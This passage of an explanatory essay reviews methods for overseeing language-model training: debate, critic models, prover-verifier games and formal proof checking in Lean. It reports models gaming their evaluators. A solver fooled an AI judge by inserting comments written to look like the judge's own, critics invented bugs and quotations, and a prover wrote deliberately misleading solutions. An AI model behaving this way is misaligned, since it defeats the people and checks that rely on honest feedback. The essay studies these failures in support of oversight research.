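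Debate helped language model judges less consistently. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance, and a small open model's fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. These results matter because a developer would need models to judge most debates during training. The study also had no specialists to judge the debates or check its statements. No one had trained the debaters to win or told them to use the rhetorical tricks that swayed readers of the detective stories.

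### Critics that argue against an answer

Developers can give the evaluator a list of an answer's possible faults instead of a full debate. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to do this for computer code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs and described them, which gave the researchers known errors to train the model on. On errors that ChatGPT had made naturally, evaluators preferred the model's critiques to people's in 63% of cases, and the model caught more bugs than paid reviewers did. It also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and raised fewer false alarms.

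The critic gives evaluators a place to look, which knowledge alone does not. But the researchers trained the critic with RLHF too. If evaluators can't tell a real bug from a plausible invented one, training on their approval can reward the critic for inventing bugs.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) made the critic part of training. (RLAIF is the variant of RLHF in which a model gives the feedback.) They trained one model from Google's Gemini family both to solve competition-style mathematics problems and to criticise solutions. A weaker Gemini model, which stayed fixed during training, judged eight times whether each solution's final answer was right. If six of the eight verdicts favoured the solution, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers used an answer key only to measure this model's results.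 For comparison, they trained another copy using the answer key.

Without a critic, the solver soon learned to fool the judge. About 30% of the way through training, some 90% of its solutions contained comments written to look like the judge's own. Its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed informative for much longer, and the solver kept its accuracy.

| Training | Best accuracy on new problems |
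|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The best accuracy improves only slightly. Avoiding the later decline is more valuable, because a developer without an answer key would not know when to stop training. Kenton and colleagues also tried showing the judge two solutions at a time, as ordinary RLHF does with people. The solver learned to fool the judge faster, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness.

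To be selected, a wrong answer now has to hold up against a critique as well as look right. But a strong critique can also get a right answer rejected. In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote very long critiques and won on almost every problem. The researchers prevented this by limiting critiques to 150 words, which may be too few to explain a subtle error.

The judge's own ability still mattered. When the researchers stopped the judge from reasoning at length, the critic began inventing quotations and claiming that the solver had misread the question, and the judge often believed it. Letting the solver reply made up for much of this weakness. In another test, the critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones when the researchers rewarded it only for that, but it made slow progress when its reward depended on persuading the judge of the truth. Convincing a judge that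 an error exists is a separate problem from finding it, and might be easier with an expert judge. Kenton and colleagues used no human judges, so they could not test this.

### Answers that are easier to check

Developers can also train models to write answers that are easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI found that training a model only to get school mathematics problems right can make its solutions harder to follow. They trained a small model to recognise correct solutions, and a stronger one to write correct solutions that the small model would accept. They also trained the stronger model to write wrong solutions that the small model would accept, and used these to train the small model to detect errors better.

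As training went on, people working under a time limit became better at judging the helpful solutions and worse at judging the misleading ones. The same process produced either clearer answers or intended sophistry, depending on the reward. It also needed an answer key, so a developer who wants clearer answers in subjects without one has to hope that the model will write clearly there too.

A clear layout does not replace expert feedback or assisted checking. When Kenton and colleagues told their solver to set out its work in short numbered steps, its accuracy peaked lower than before and then fell quickly. They suspect the format interfered with the mathematics.

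Mathematicians can check proofs more strictly with a proof assistant such as Lean. An author writes the statement and the proof in a formal language, and a small program checks that every step follows from the definitions and permitted assumptions, so confident wording has no effect. The referees at Harvard had to discover that one AI proof relied on a theorem missing from the paper it cited, and that another used a result about almost every point as if it covered every point. Neither step would pass in Lean. The author would have to prove the missing theorem or list it as an assumption, and the result about almost every point would not match what the next step required.

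Nobody then needs to judge whether the argument is sound, but someone still has to check that the formal statement matches what was intended. Suppose a company wants a proof that a program sorts lists correctly, and the formal statement only requires the output to be in order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The statement also has to require that the output cont ​ain the same entries as the input, each the same number of times.

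Such gaps can be hard to see because formal definitions may differ from familiar ones. In Lean's arithmetic for non-negative whole numbers, 3 − 5 equals 0, so a formula can look right but mean something unexpected. Contradictory assumptions are worse because they allow any statement to be proved.

If people write the statement and training rewards only proofs that pass, an argument with a hidden error earns no reward. If the model also writes the statement and people approve it, training can favour statements that look right but are easier to prove. Checking a statement of a few lines is far less work than refereeing a long proof, although the reader needs to know both the subject and the formal language. Expertise clearly helps with this task, since an experienced programmer might think of the empty list at once.
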